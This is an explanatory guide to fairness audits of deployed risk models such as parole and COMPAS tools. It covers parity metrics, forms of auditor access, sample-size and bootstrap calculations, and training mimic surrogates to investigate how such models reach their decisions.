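# Auditing a deployed model from its predictions or from a retrained replica

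## What is measured and what the auditor may be given

An algorithm audit evaluates an automated decision system for accountability. A common kind, the fairness audit, compares how the system treats different groups of people. Suppose a parole board consults a model before it releases anyone from prison. The model estimates how likely each prisoner is to be arrested again within three years and flags those whose risk is high. An outside auditor, perhaps a journalist or an academic, wants to know whether the model flags Black prisoners more often than White prisoners.

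If the board hands over the model's predictions, the auditor can answer by counting. If it does not, the auditor may still have data on past prisoners and what happened to them, and can use those data to train a copy of the model and audit the copy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) compares the two routes in simulations, one of which uses parole records from the US state of Georgia. Here, the deployed model is the one the board uses, and the audit data are the auditor's records, with one row per person.

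### From a score to a confusion matrix

The board's model is a binary classifier, a rule that sorts each case into one of two classes, here "flagged" and "cleared". Its inputs, called features, are recorded facts about a person, such as age at release or number of earlier convictions. Like many such models, it first produces a score, which is then compared with a threshold to reach a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a prisoner whose estimated risk is 0.62 is flagged and one at 0.41 is cleared. With a threshold of 0.7, both would be cleared. Changing the threshold can therefore change the size of a disparity, even though the underlying model stays the same.

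The auditor also needs to know each person's protected group, a category such as race or sex on which discrimination would be unlawful or wrong. Fairness researchers usually call the group at risk of discrimination underprivileged and the comparison group privileged. The last piece of data is the ground truth, the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict. Despite its name, it may be inaccurate. An arrest record, for example, shows what the police did and not whether the person committed a crime. Zaccour and colleagues cite racial bias in re-arrests as a reason to start with a metric that doesn't use the outcome. Ground truth also exists only for the people the board released.

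Suppose that the audit data cover 400 people whom the board released, some of them despite a flag. A confusion matrix is a table that sets the model's decisions against the outcomes. The auditor draws up one for each group, shown here side by side with invented counts:

| | Black, no new arrest | Black, new arrest | White, no new arrest | White, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cleared | 60 | 20 | 90 | 24 |
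| Model flagged | 40 | 80 | 30 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 120 | 80 |

The standard names for these cells depend on which answer counts as "positive". AIF360, an open-source IBM toolkit for measuring fairness, treats the favourable answer as positive, which for a prisoner means not being flagged. Under this convention, a true positive is a person the model did not flag who had no new arrest, and a false positive is a person it did not flag who had a new arrest. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with no new arrest whom the model did not flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom it did not flag.

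### Three parity metrics

A parity metric is a number that compares a model's outputs or errors between two groups, with 0 meaning no difference. The simplest is the statistical parity difference (SPD). It compares how often each group gets the favourable answer, whatever happened afterwards:

SPD = (share of Black people cleared) − (share of White people cleared)
= 80/200 − 114/200 = 0.40 − 0.57 = −0.17

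The model flags 60 percent of the Black prisoners and 43 percent of the White ones. An auditor can compute SPD from predictions and group labels alone. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, chose it for one audit because the data holder had withheld the ground truth on privacy grounds.

The other two metrics bring in the outcome. Both go back to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who argued that people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, whatever their group. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) measures departures from that standard. For the parole model it asks whether people who stayed free of arrest had the same chance of being clear of a flag:

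EOD = TPR(Black) − TPR(White)
= 60/100 − 90/120 = 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a stricter standard, equalized odds, under which both the true positive rates and the false positive rates must match. The average odds difference (AOD) takes the mean of the two gaps:

AOD = ½ × [(FPR(Black) − FPR(White)) + (TPR(Black) − TPR(White))]
= ½ × [(20/100 − 24/80) + (0.60 − 0.75)] = ½ × [−0.10 − 0.15] = −0.125

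All three numbers are negative, which here means a disadvantage for Black prisoners. The convention is to count favourable answers and subtract the privileged group's rate from the underprivileged group's. Zaccour and colleagues subtract in the same order and read a negative SPD as a sign that the model flags Black people more often, which fits only if they also count favourable answers. If the auditor counted flags instead, SPD and AOD would keep their size and change sign, to +0.17 and +0.125. EOD would become a different quantity, the gap in flags among people with a new arrest, which is 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10.

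*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive value indicates discrimination against the protected group. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, by Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), uses absolute values, which suit a test of whether a gap exceeds a legal tolerance but do not show which group is worse off. If an audit report gives only "0.17", readers cannot tell which convention it uses or which group is worse off.

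The metrics can also disagree about the same model. In the example, half of the Black prisoners and 60 percent of the White prisoners had no new arrest. A model that made no mistakes would clear exactly those people, so its EOD and AOD would be 0 but its SPD would be −0.10. Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity partly because a model with no mistakes can fail it. They add that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. But metrics that rely on the outcome, such as EOD and AOD, inherit any bias in it.

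The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* points out that AOD can hide gaps in opposite directions because they cancel. If the parole model had cleared only 4 of the 80 White prisoners with a new arrest, the gap in false positive rates would be 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15. Averaged with the −0.15 gap in true positive rates, this would give an AOD of 0. AIF360 has a variant that averages the absolute gaps, which would give 0.15 here, but reporting the two gaps separately is more informative than either average.

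Some rules compare groups by a ratio. New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools requires impact ratios, as Cen and Alur (2024) describe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The parole model's ratio is 0.40/0.57, or about 0.70, which would fall short of the "80% rule" from US discrimination law.

The measures above all come from the eight counts in the confusion matrices. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on prediction, group and outcome, not on the features or the model's internal workings. An outsider can therefore use them. But quite different causes can produce the same eight counts, and an auditor can't distinguish those causes with any oblivious measure.

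### Four forms of access

What the auditor can compute depends on what the board, or someone else, provides. There are four main cases. In the first, the auditor receives only group totals, in the form of confusion matrices. In the second, the auditor receives individual rows with stored predictions, which are outputs the model has already produced for a fixed set of people. In the third, the auditor receives rows and query access, which means they can send chosen inputs to the deployed model and see its outputs. In the fourth, the auditor receives rows with features, groups and outcomes but no predictions, along with some information about how the board built its model. This information includes the model class, such as logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees, and its settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, but not the weights, which are the numbers the model learned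 in training.

| What the auditor holds | Individual rows | Deployed model's predictions | Can try new inputs | Model class and settings | Scenario in Zaccour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group totals only | No | As totals | No | No | A |
| Rows with stored predictions | Yes | Yes | No | No | B |
| Rows plus query access | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes | No | B |
| Rows and outcomes, no predictions | Yes | No | No | Yes | C |

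Zaccour and colleagues treat stored predictions and query access as one scenario, since an auditor can compute parity metrics from either. But only query access would let the auditor of the parole model submit the same record twice, changing only the age, or submit records for people who appear in no file.

Real audits have used each form, or something close to it. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only confusion matrices, and its findings served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica worked from stored predictions, using a public records request to get individual data on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Koulish and Evans needed court orders to get similar data on a risk tool used by US immigration authorities.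 Lum and Isaac had the model and the data separately. They ran PredPol, a predictive policing system, on de-identified police records and compared the results with a synthetic population.

There is less evidence from practice for the fourth form. Zaccour and colleagues point to La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit that audited the family allowance fund's fraud detection algorithm in 2023. It could not query the model and had no dataset with outcomes. It reconstructed the model from what it knew of the objective function (the quantity that training optimises) and tested the reconstruction on made-up typical cases. La Quadrature du Net had less to work with than the fourth row of the table assumes, so the real audit was somewhat harder than the scenario it illustrates.

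### Black, grey and white boxes

Much of the literature instead describes access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted these labels from software testing and security into a typology for AI audits. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings. White-box access is full access, including the weights and the ability to train the model further. The paper also adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers contextual information such as documentation, training data and settings.

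By these definitions, only the third form of access above is fully black-box. Group totals and stored predictions are not, because the auditor cannot choose the inputs, although Zaccour and colleagues call both "black-box". The fourth form is purely outside-the-box, because the auditor has information about the model but no access to it. Usage varies even more elsewhere, so it is clearer to state what the auditor has. Pitsiorlas and colleagues apply the three labels to decisions, scores and logits (scores before their conversion to probabilities), while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs and other records of a deployed system.

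Deeper access matters less for parity metrics than the debate over it might suggest. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers built on synthetic data. They varied the number of queries available to each network, the network's size, and whether it received only predictions or also the classifier's internal layers. Data and computing power affected accuracy more than depth of access did. The classifiers were far simpler than many deployed systems, but the result is unsurprising because the gap is calculated from the outputs.

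### Why predictions are missing

An auditor who needs only outputs may still not get them, sometimes because the organisation refuses. The Dutch government would not allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud detection system, and the UK government dropped a biased visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge without releasing further information about it. Companies cite intellectual property or argue that openness would help people game the system. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, shut down a project monitoring Instagram after threats from Facebook.

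The law supports some of these refusals. Cen and Alur note that California's consumer privacy act does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that the EU's data protection regulation limits the handling of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate. The commercial worries also have some basis. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use query access to reverse engineer a model's characteristics or extract its training data. As of November 2026, they describe the dispute between auditors and companies as unresolved.

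The auditor can also get data without going through the organisation. For example, former prisoners might donate their records to a research project, including what happened to them after release. These records could supply features and outcomes for many people, but none of the model's predictions about them.

### Replicas and mimics

An auditor in this position has to study a surrogate, a stand-in for the deployed model. Unfortunately the word covers two different things. A replica is a model trained on ground truth, in the hope that the same kind of model and similar data will lead to similar behaviour. A mimic is a model trained to reproduce the deployed model's predictions. (Pitsiorlas and colleagues use "surrogate" in yet another sense, for a substitute metric computed on scores instead of decisions.)

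In the parole example, the deployed model flagged 40 Black prisoners who had no new arrest. A replica is trained with the label "no new arrest" for these people, which pushes it towards clearing them, while a mimic is trained with the label "flagged" and learns to flag people like them. The two sets of labels differ for 114 of the 400 people, exactly those the deployed model got wrong. EOD and AOD compare these errors between groups.

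A mimic requires the deployed model's predictions. An auditor who has those can compute parity metrics directly, so auditors usually build a mimic to investigate how the model reaches its decisions. A replica requires no predictions, so it is the option left in the fourth form of access. But a replica is a new model, and Cen and Alur stress that the same training data or the same training procedure can lead to many different models, which may differ substantially in accuracy and fairness (model multiplicity). Of the kinds of access they compare, only access to the trained model itself avoids this problem.

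## Measuring disparities from the deployed model's own predictions

An auditor who has the deployed model's own predictions can measure disparities by counting. The auditor still needs to choose the metric before seeing the results, because critics can fairly dismiss one chosen afterward.

1. Fix the question and the metric. If the question is whether the model flags Black prisoners more often, the metric is the statistical parity difference (SPD). If it is whether the model flags more of the Black prisoners who then stay free of arrest, the metric is the equal opportunity difference (EOD). The auditor should also decide now how large a gap would matter.
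2. Obtain rows with predictions. Each row needs the person's group and the model's decision, plus the outcome if the metric depends on it.
3. Check that the rows represent the people on whom the board uses the model.
4. Compute the metric.
5. Attach an interval that shows how far sampling error, the error from measuring on a finite number of rows, could have moved the result.
6. State the finding, with the metric, its sign convention, the number of rows in each group and the interval.

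Suppose the auditor has set a tolerance of 0.05. The model fails if the whole interval lies beyond 0.05 and passes if the whole interval lies within it. If the interval contains 0.05, the auditor should report that the data are inconclusive. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that pass-or-fail verdicts in such borderline cases can change when the same models are run under different numerical settings. This happened to 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained 0.05 and to none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. The authors made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it is suggestive and not a formal test.

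### How many rows an audit needs

The interval comes from a short calculation. Count each person's decision as 1 if the model flags them and 0 if it clears them. If the model flags a share p of a large population, the decision for one randomly drawn person has variance p(1−p), and the average over n independent people has variance p(1−p)/n. The auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's. Because the groups contain different people, their errors are independent and the variances add. The square root of the sum is the standard error (SE):

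SE = √( p1(1−p1)/n1 + p0(1−p0)/n0 )

Here p1 and n1 are the share flagged and the number of rows in the underprivileged group, and p0 and n0 are the same quantities in the privileged group. Counting clearances instead of flags gives the same standard error. With enough rows, about 95 percent of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the usual margin of error is 1.96 × SE. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) proved a central limit theorem for SPD that justifies this margin in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, and their variance term simplifies to the same formula.

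In the parole example, the model cleared 40 percent of 200 Black prisoners and 57 percent of 200 White ones. The standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.57 × 0.43/200), or 0.049, and the margin of error is about 0.10. The SPD of −0.17 therefore has an interval from −0.27 to −0.07. The auditor can rule out parity but can't tell whether the gap is closer to 7 or 27 percentage points.

The auditor can also use this calculation to choose a sample size. Suppose the model flags about 70 percent of each group, so that p(1−p) is 0.21. With N rows split equally between the two groups, the standard error is √(0.84/N). Setting 1.96 times this equal to 0.05 gives N = 0.84 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,300 rows.

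| Split between the groups | Margin of error | Total rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | ±0.05 | about 1,300 |
| 50/50 | ±0.02 | about 8,100 |
| 90/10 | ±0.05 | about 3,600 |
| 90/10 | ±0.02 | about 22,400 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many rows. An uneven split requires more rows because the smaller group contributes most of the error. Of the 3,600 rows in the third line, only 360 come from the smaller group, yet they account for 90 percent of the variance. Adding rows from the larger group would barely reduce the margin. For this reason, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures sample size by the number of rows required from each group instead of the total. Zaccour and colleagues warn against samples of fewer than 1,000 rows, based on their simulations. At 1,000 rows, the equal-groups example above has a margin of about ±0.057, which is small enough to detect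 a gap of 0.17 but not one of 0.03.

### Error rates and scarce outcomes

Metrics based on error rates usually need more rows, because they use only the people with a particular outcome. EOD, for example, excludes everyone with a new arrest. In the parole example, this leaves 220 of the 400 people, and the margin grows from 0.10 to 0.12. If only one person in five had the relevant outcome, the audit would need about 6,500 rows instead of the 1,300 in the table.

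*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) works through a harder case, in which the smaller group makes up 20 percent of the data, 20 percent of each group has the outcome of interest, and the true positive rates are 95 and 90 percent. An auditor would need at least 96,000 rows with known outcomes to have a 95 percent chance of estimating the gap of 0.05 to within 0.01. The formula gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower rate. Estimating a gap of the same size in flagging rates would take only a fifth as many rows, because those rates use everyone rather than only people with the outcome.

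Small samples can also mislead an auditor about which group is worse off. Ji and colleagues repeatedly drew 50, 100 or 200 rows from four datasets and estimated the gap in true positive rates. Many estimates were two or three times too large, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

The average odds difference (AOD) is a partial exception. It averages two gaps measured on different people, so some of the error cancels. In the parole example, its margin is 0.09, slightly smaller than SPD's. This advantage disappears when one outcome is rare, because one of the two gaps is then estimated from very few people. The average can also hide weak evidence for one of the gaps. In the example, the interval for AOD excludes zero, but the gap in false positive rates is −0.10 with a margin of 0.13, so it could be zero.

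Sometimes an auditor has many predictions but few outcomes. In medicine, an expert may need 2 to 15 minutes to label a single image, according to Gao and Gronsbell (2025) in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*. They propose using the rows with outcomes to learn, within each group, how the outcome relates to the model's score and other recorded facts. The auditor then fills in an expected outcome for every other row and computes the metric on those rows. In two audits of real medical data, this cut the variance by about half, roughly the effect of doubling the number of labelled rows. Ji and colleagues had earlier proposed a Bayesian method with the same aim. Gao and Gronsbell object that it assumes a particular mathematical form for the relationship and can give precise but biased answers when that assumption is wrong.

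Their own method requires the labelled rows to be chosen at random. An auditor who pays experts to label images can do this, but the parole auditor can't, because the board chose whom to release.

### When to use the bootstrap

The formula assumes that the metric is a simple difference in proportions and that the rows are independent. When either assumption fails, auditors usually use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the metric on this sample and repeat the process many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. Zaccour and colleagues used 500 repetitions for each audit. The method works for impact ratios, the average of absolute gaps, and other metrics whose standard errors are hard to derive.

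If one person can supply several rows, the auditor should resample people rather than rows. *Same Model, Different People* includes a comparison of true positive rates between groups with only 43 and 31 hospital encounters, from 38 and 24 patients. Two visits by the same patient provide less information than visits by two patients, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

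The bootstrap is unreliable for very small groups, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns. If the model flags all 12 members of a group, every resample will show a flagging rate of 100 percent, so the interval will have zero width. The standard-error formula has the same problem, because p(1−p) is zero. Ferrara and colleagues switch methods when fewer than 30 people fall into any of the four cells (flagged or cleared, in the group or outside it). They start by treating all combinations of the underlying proportions as equally plausible, update on the counts, and draw from the resulting distribution to obtain an interval. *Same Model, Different People* instead leaves small groups out, requiring at least 100 rows for a group's selection rate and at least 30 people with each outcome for its error rates.

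No method can establish a disparity in a group that is too small. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model gives the unfavourable answer to half the population, at least 9 people in a group of 10 must receive it before an auditor can establish a disadvantage at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the model gives that answer to 90 percent of the population, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them receive it.

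### Stored predictions and queries

Stored predictions and queries both suffice for these calculations, but they measure somewhat different things. Stored predictions record the decisions the model made about real people at the time, using the data officials entered, including any mistakes. If the parole board entered the wrong number of earlier convictions for some prisoners, the effects will show up in the stored predictions, but someone who queries the model with corrected records will miss them.

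Query access lets the auditor experiment, for instance by resubmitting a prisoner's record with only the age changed. If the decision changes, the change in age caused it. Repeating this for several hundred records shows how often age matters and in which direction. Stored predictions can show only that the model flags younger prisoners more often, which might be because they differ from older prisoners in other ways.

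Single-input tests do not replace parity metrics. Even if changing the recorded race changes no decisions, the model may still flag Black prisoners more often because it relies on, say, the neighbourhood where they lived. The altered records may also describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years in prison. Queries also require every feature the model uses, and an auditor with an incomplete file may get misleading answers. Both kinds of access depend on the organisation providing genuine and current outputs.

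To measure a parity metric with queries, it is often best to submit the records of a representative set of real people, which gives the auditor something close to stored predictions. An auditor who has stored predictions and can also query the model might first check the stored predictions for a gap, then use queries to look for its source.

### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

The best-known audit of this kind, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, used stored predictions. ProPublica requested the scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. It chose the county because it is large, used COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The office supplied scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial.

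The scores came without outcomes, so the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent had a wrong match. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated everything above 4 (its "medium" and "high" categories) as higher risk. The main comparison covered the 7,214 people with enough follow-up, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

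| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica counts a higher-risk rating as the "positive" answer, the reverse of the AIF360 convention. Its false positive rate is therefore the share of defendants COMPAS rated higher risk among those who did not reoffend. That rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. In the terms used for the parole model, the EOD is −0.21. The standard-error formula gives a margin of about 0.03, so chance can't explain the gap.

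Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded mainly by arguing that ProPublica had ignored the base rate, meaning the share of each group that reoffends, and had compared the wrong errors. Northpointe preferred to measure how often a given rating was wrong. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of White defendants did not reoffend. By that measure, COMPAS treated the groups about equally, and the difference of 4 percentage points is roughly the size of its margin of error.

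ProPublica defended its choice by pointing to a regression in which Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than White defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for criminal history, age, gender and whether the person later reoffended. Northpointe had also objected to grouping the medium and high categories. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their White counterparts to get a high score.

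Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the measures they preferred are linked, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates in ProPublica's sense. For any classifier and any group,

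FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 0.45, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 0.23, for White defendants. The first factor depends only on the base rate, which was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. If the other two factors had been the same for both groups, COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. No tool can equalise all three measures unless the base rates are equal or it makes no mistakes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists similar results for calibration, which requires that a given score correspond to the same risk in every group.

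*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the measure an auditor should use depends on the decision. A false positive in a detention decision means holding someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter most. When a positive result only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter more. Some dispute the focus on false positive rates in detention decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that unequal false positive rates were not a measure of racial bias under her definition, and that most other researchers did not use them as one.

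Zaccour and colleagues attribute disputes like this one largely to poor access and suggest that better access could avoid them, but the COMPAS case does not support this well. Northpointe had complete access to its own model, analysed the same data as ProPublica, and reached the opposite conclusion. More data would have made the estimates more precise without changing which error each side thought important.

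Better access would have settled some smaller points. For example, Northpointe suggested that it might have scaled different defendants' scores against different reference populations, but outsiders could not check this. ProPublica also could not say what caused the gap. It reported that Northpointe had shared only the basics of its formula and kept the specific calculations secret. Other researchers later tried to reconstruct those calculations.

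### When the rows come from the wrong people

The intervals above don't account for differences between the audit sample and the population on which the organisation uses the model. The parole auditor has this problem because the 400 rows cover only people whom the board released. Suppose the board also considered and refused 200 more prisoners from each group, all of whom the model had flagged. Across everyone considered, the model cleared 80 of 400 Black prisoners and 114 of 400 White prisoners. The SPD is then −0.085, half the gap that the auditor measured.

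Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's journalists had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 reoffenders in the data who should have been dropped, and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

Correcting the error did not change false positive rates, because the extra people had all reoffended. False negative rates barely changed, because COMPAS had rated the extra reoffenders much like the others. But the share of people rated higher risk who reoffended fell from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for White defendants. The error therefore left ProPublica's central finding intact but affected the measures preferred by Northpointe, which had used the same data without noticing the problem.

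*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) shows how much bias an unrepresentative sample can cause. It measures the distance between two populations by α, the largest difference between them in the share of people who meet any given description. The paper proves that the error in a parity metric can be as large as α, so it can grow linearly with the distance. The proof uses an artificial model, which we can illustrate by changing the parole example. Suppose the model treats local prisoners of both races alike but flags prisoners transferred from other states purely by race. The board never considers transferred prisoners, so the true gap is 0. If transferred prisoners make up 10 percent of each group in the auditor's file, the auditor will measure a gap of 0.10.

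The theorem shows only that such an error is possible. A model that treats transferred and local prisoners alike would produce no error. The error can also exceed α, because a small difference between populations can be a large difference within a small group. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population, and the auditor's file differs only in that group, by 2 percent of all rows, then a fifth of the group is affected and its flagging rate could be wrong by 0.20.

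Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested the effect on real records. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then measured the gap between men and women using people from other states. The true gap in California was 0.01, but the estimates were off by about 0.13 on average. Data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have led the auditor to the wrong conclusion about the model.

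Collecting more rows of the same kind only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated an auditor who queried a model with invented people, choosing each characteristic at random from its possible values. As the number of queries grew, the estimate settled on an incorrect figure.

The simplest protection is to ask the organisation for a random sample from the log of everyone the model has scored. If the rows come from elsewhere, the auditor can compare their ages, offences and regions with published totals and give more weight to underrepresented people. Weighting can correct only for differences the auditor can see, and it can't restore people who are missing altogether. For SPD, the parole auditor can avoid the gap in the file by also asking for predictions on the prisoners the board refused, because SPD doesn't require the outcomes that these prisoners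 lack.

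## Training a surrogate on the deployed model's predictions

Parity metrics measure the size of a gap but don't show which inputs produce it. An auditor with only stored predictions can't look for the cause by changing one input at a time, but can train a mimic and inspect it. Mimics also help when queries are expensive, because the mimic trained so far can guide the choice of the next query.

### Comparing the scores with the outcomes

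*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for an auditor who has risk scores, outcomes and at least some of the features but can't submit new cases. The auditor trains a mimic to predict the risk scores and a second model, on the same rows and features, to predict the outcomes. The second model is built like a replica but serves as a benchmark rather than a stand-in for the deployed model. If the two models treat a feature differently, the deployed model may be giving that feature more or less weight than the outcomes support.

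The comparison works only if people can read both models and subtract one from the other. There is no obvious way to subtract one neural network or decision tree from another, so Tan and colleagues used additive models, which have the form

prediction = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(earlier convictions) + … + terms for pairs of features

Each f is a curve showing how much a feature adds to the prediction at each of its values. The method has four steps.

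1. Put the scores and outcomes on a comparable scale. A score of 400 need not mean twice the risk of a score of 200. In data from the Chicago police, for example, the actual risk barely changed with the score below about 350, then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues correct for this by fitting a rising curve that converts scores into values in line with the observed log-odds of the outcome.
2. Train the mimic to minimise the average squared difference between its output and the converted score.
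3. Train the outcome model on the same people.
4. For each feature, subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic's and put a confidence interval around the difference. Repeated training on different subsets of the data supplies the interval.

Suppose the parole auditor does this and finds that the mimic adds more risk for being 20 than the outcome model does. The board's model may then be harsher on young prisoners than their arrest records warrant, though those records may themselves be biased.

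Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. One was a rule for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. They applied the rule to 126,457 stops described by 40 features. The mimic recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This was an easy test, because the rule was additive and the data contained every feature it used.

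The Chicago police had published a score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, along with 16 features, and said that the score used only 8 of them. The mimic gave weight to those 8 and almost none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model gave weight to the unused features, so they contained information about risk that the police had chosen to leave out.

Tan and colleagues include protected features in the mimic even when the organisation says it doesn't use them. If the curve for race is flat, people who are alike on the other features get about the same score whatever their race. This does not establish parity between racial groups, and neither does a query that changes only the recorded race.

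The terms for pairs of features can reveal patterns that an auditor wouldn't think to look for. In the outcome model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender, having a mortgage raised the predicted risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This effect was much weaker in the mimic. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its model as conditions changed.

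### What the method found in COMPAS

On ProPublica's data, the mimic and the outcome model gave similar results for the number of earlier offences and for ages between 20 and 70. But the mimic assigned more risk to Black defendants and to women, and less to White defendants and to men, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, although the outcome model estimated the highest risk around those ages.

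These findings are weaker than the Chicago ones because the mimic did not reproduce COMPAS well. Its root mean square error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. If scores were spread evenly over that scale, predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of about 2.9, so the mimic captured only part of what determined the scores. An error of 2 points is enough to put many defendants on the wrong side of ProPublica's line between low and higher risk.

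Neither a more flexible model nor more data reduced the error much. The error was 2.11 for a linear model, 2.00 for the additive model with pairs of features, and 2.02 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no outcomes cut the error only to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Tan and colleagues concluded that the main problem was missing features.

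They also devised a test for missing features. Suppose the board's model uses drug-test results that the auditor doesn't have, and that these results help to predict arrest. The mimic and the outcome model will then both make large errors for prisoners with unusual results. The auditor therefore checks whether the sizes of the two models' errors are correlated. A correlation near zero suggests that no important feature is missing.

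For COMPAS, the 95 percent interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the intervals included zero or came very close to it. The COMPAS correlation is clearly positive but small, and the auditor can't learn from it which features are missing or how much they matter. Some people could also be hard for both models to predict for reasons other than missing features.

Another limitation is that the test detects a missing feature only if the deployed model uses it and it helps to predict the outcome. If a model penalised people for a missing feature that had no bearing on reoffending, the omission would cause errors in the mimic but not in the outcome model, and the correlation could stay at zero. An auditor looking for discrimination would particularly want to find such a feature.

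### The dispute over age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that missing features undermine any mimic of COMPAS built on ProPublica's data. COMPAS draws on 137 variables, many of them questionnaire answers about topics such as work and drug use. If young defendants tend to answer differently from older ones, a mimic without those answers will attribute their effect to age, and its age curve may look nothing like the one inside COMPAS. They direct this criticism at an earlier attempt that used a generalized additive model, the type Tan and colleagues had chosen.

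They tried to avoid the problem by working from the documentation, which describes the COMPAS score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and several subscales built from the questionnaire and criminal record. Only the two ages can lower the score. If someone has just been arrested for the first time and has the lowest possible value on every subscale, only age contributes to their score, and nobody of the same age can score lower. If the formula is linear in age, as the documentation states, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line.

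Plotted against age, the lowest COMPAS general recidivism scores, before conversion to the scale of 1 to 10, formed a bent line. They fell by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS probably does not depend on age in the way its documentation states.

This reconstruction assumes that, at most ages, the data include at least one person with the lowest value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history, but they had none of the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They fitted the line for the general score to only 100 people. The published equation might also be shorthand for a formula that transforms age before weighting it, and only the company could confirm the reconstruction.

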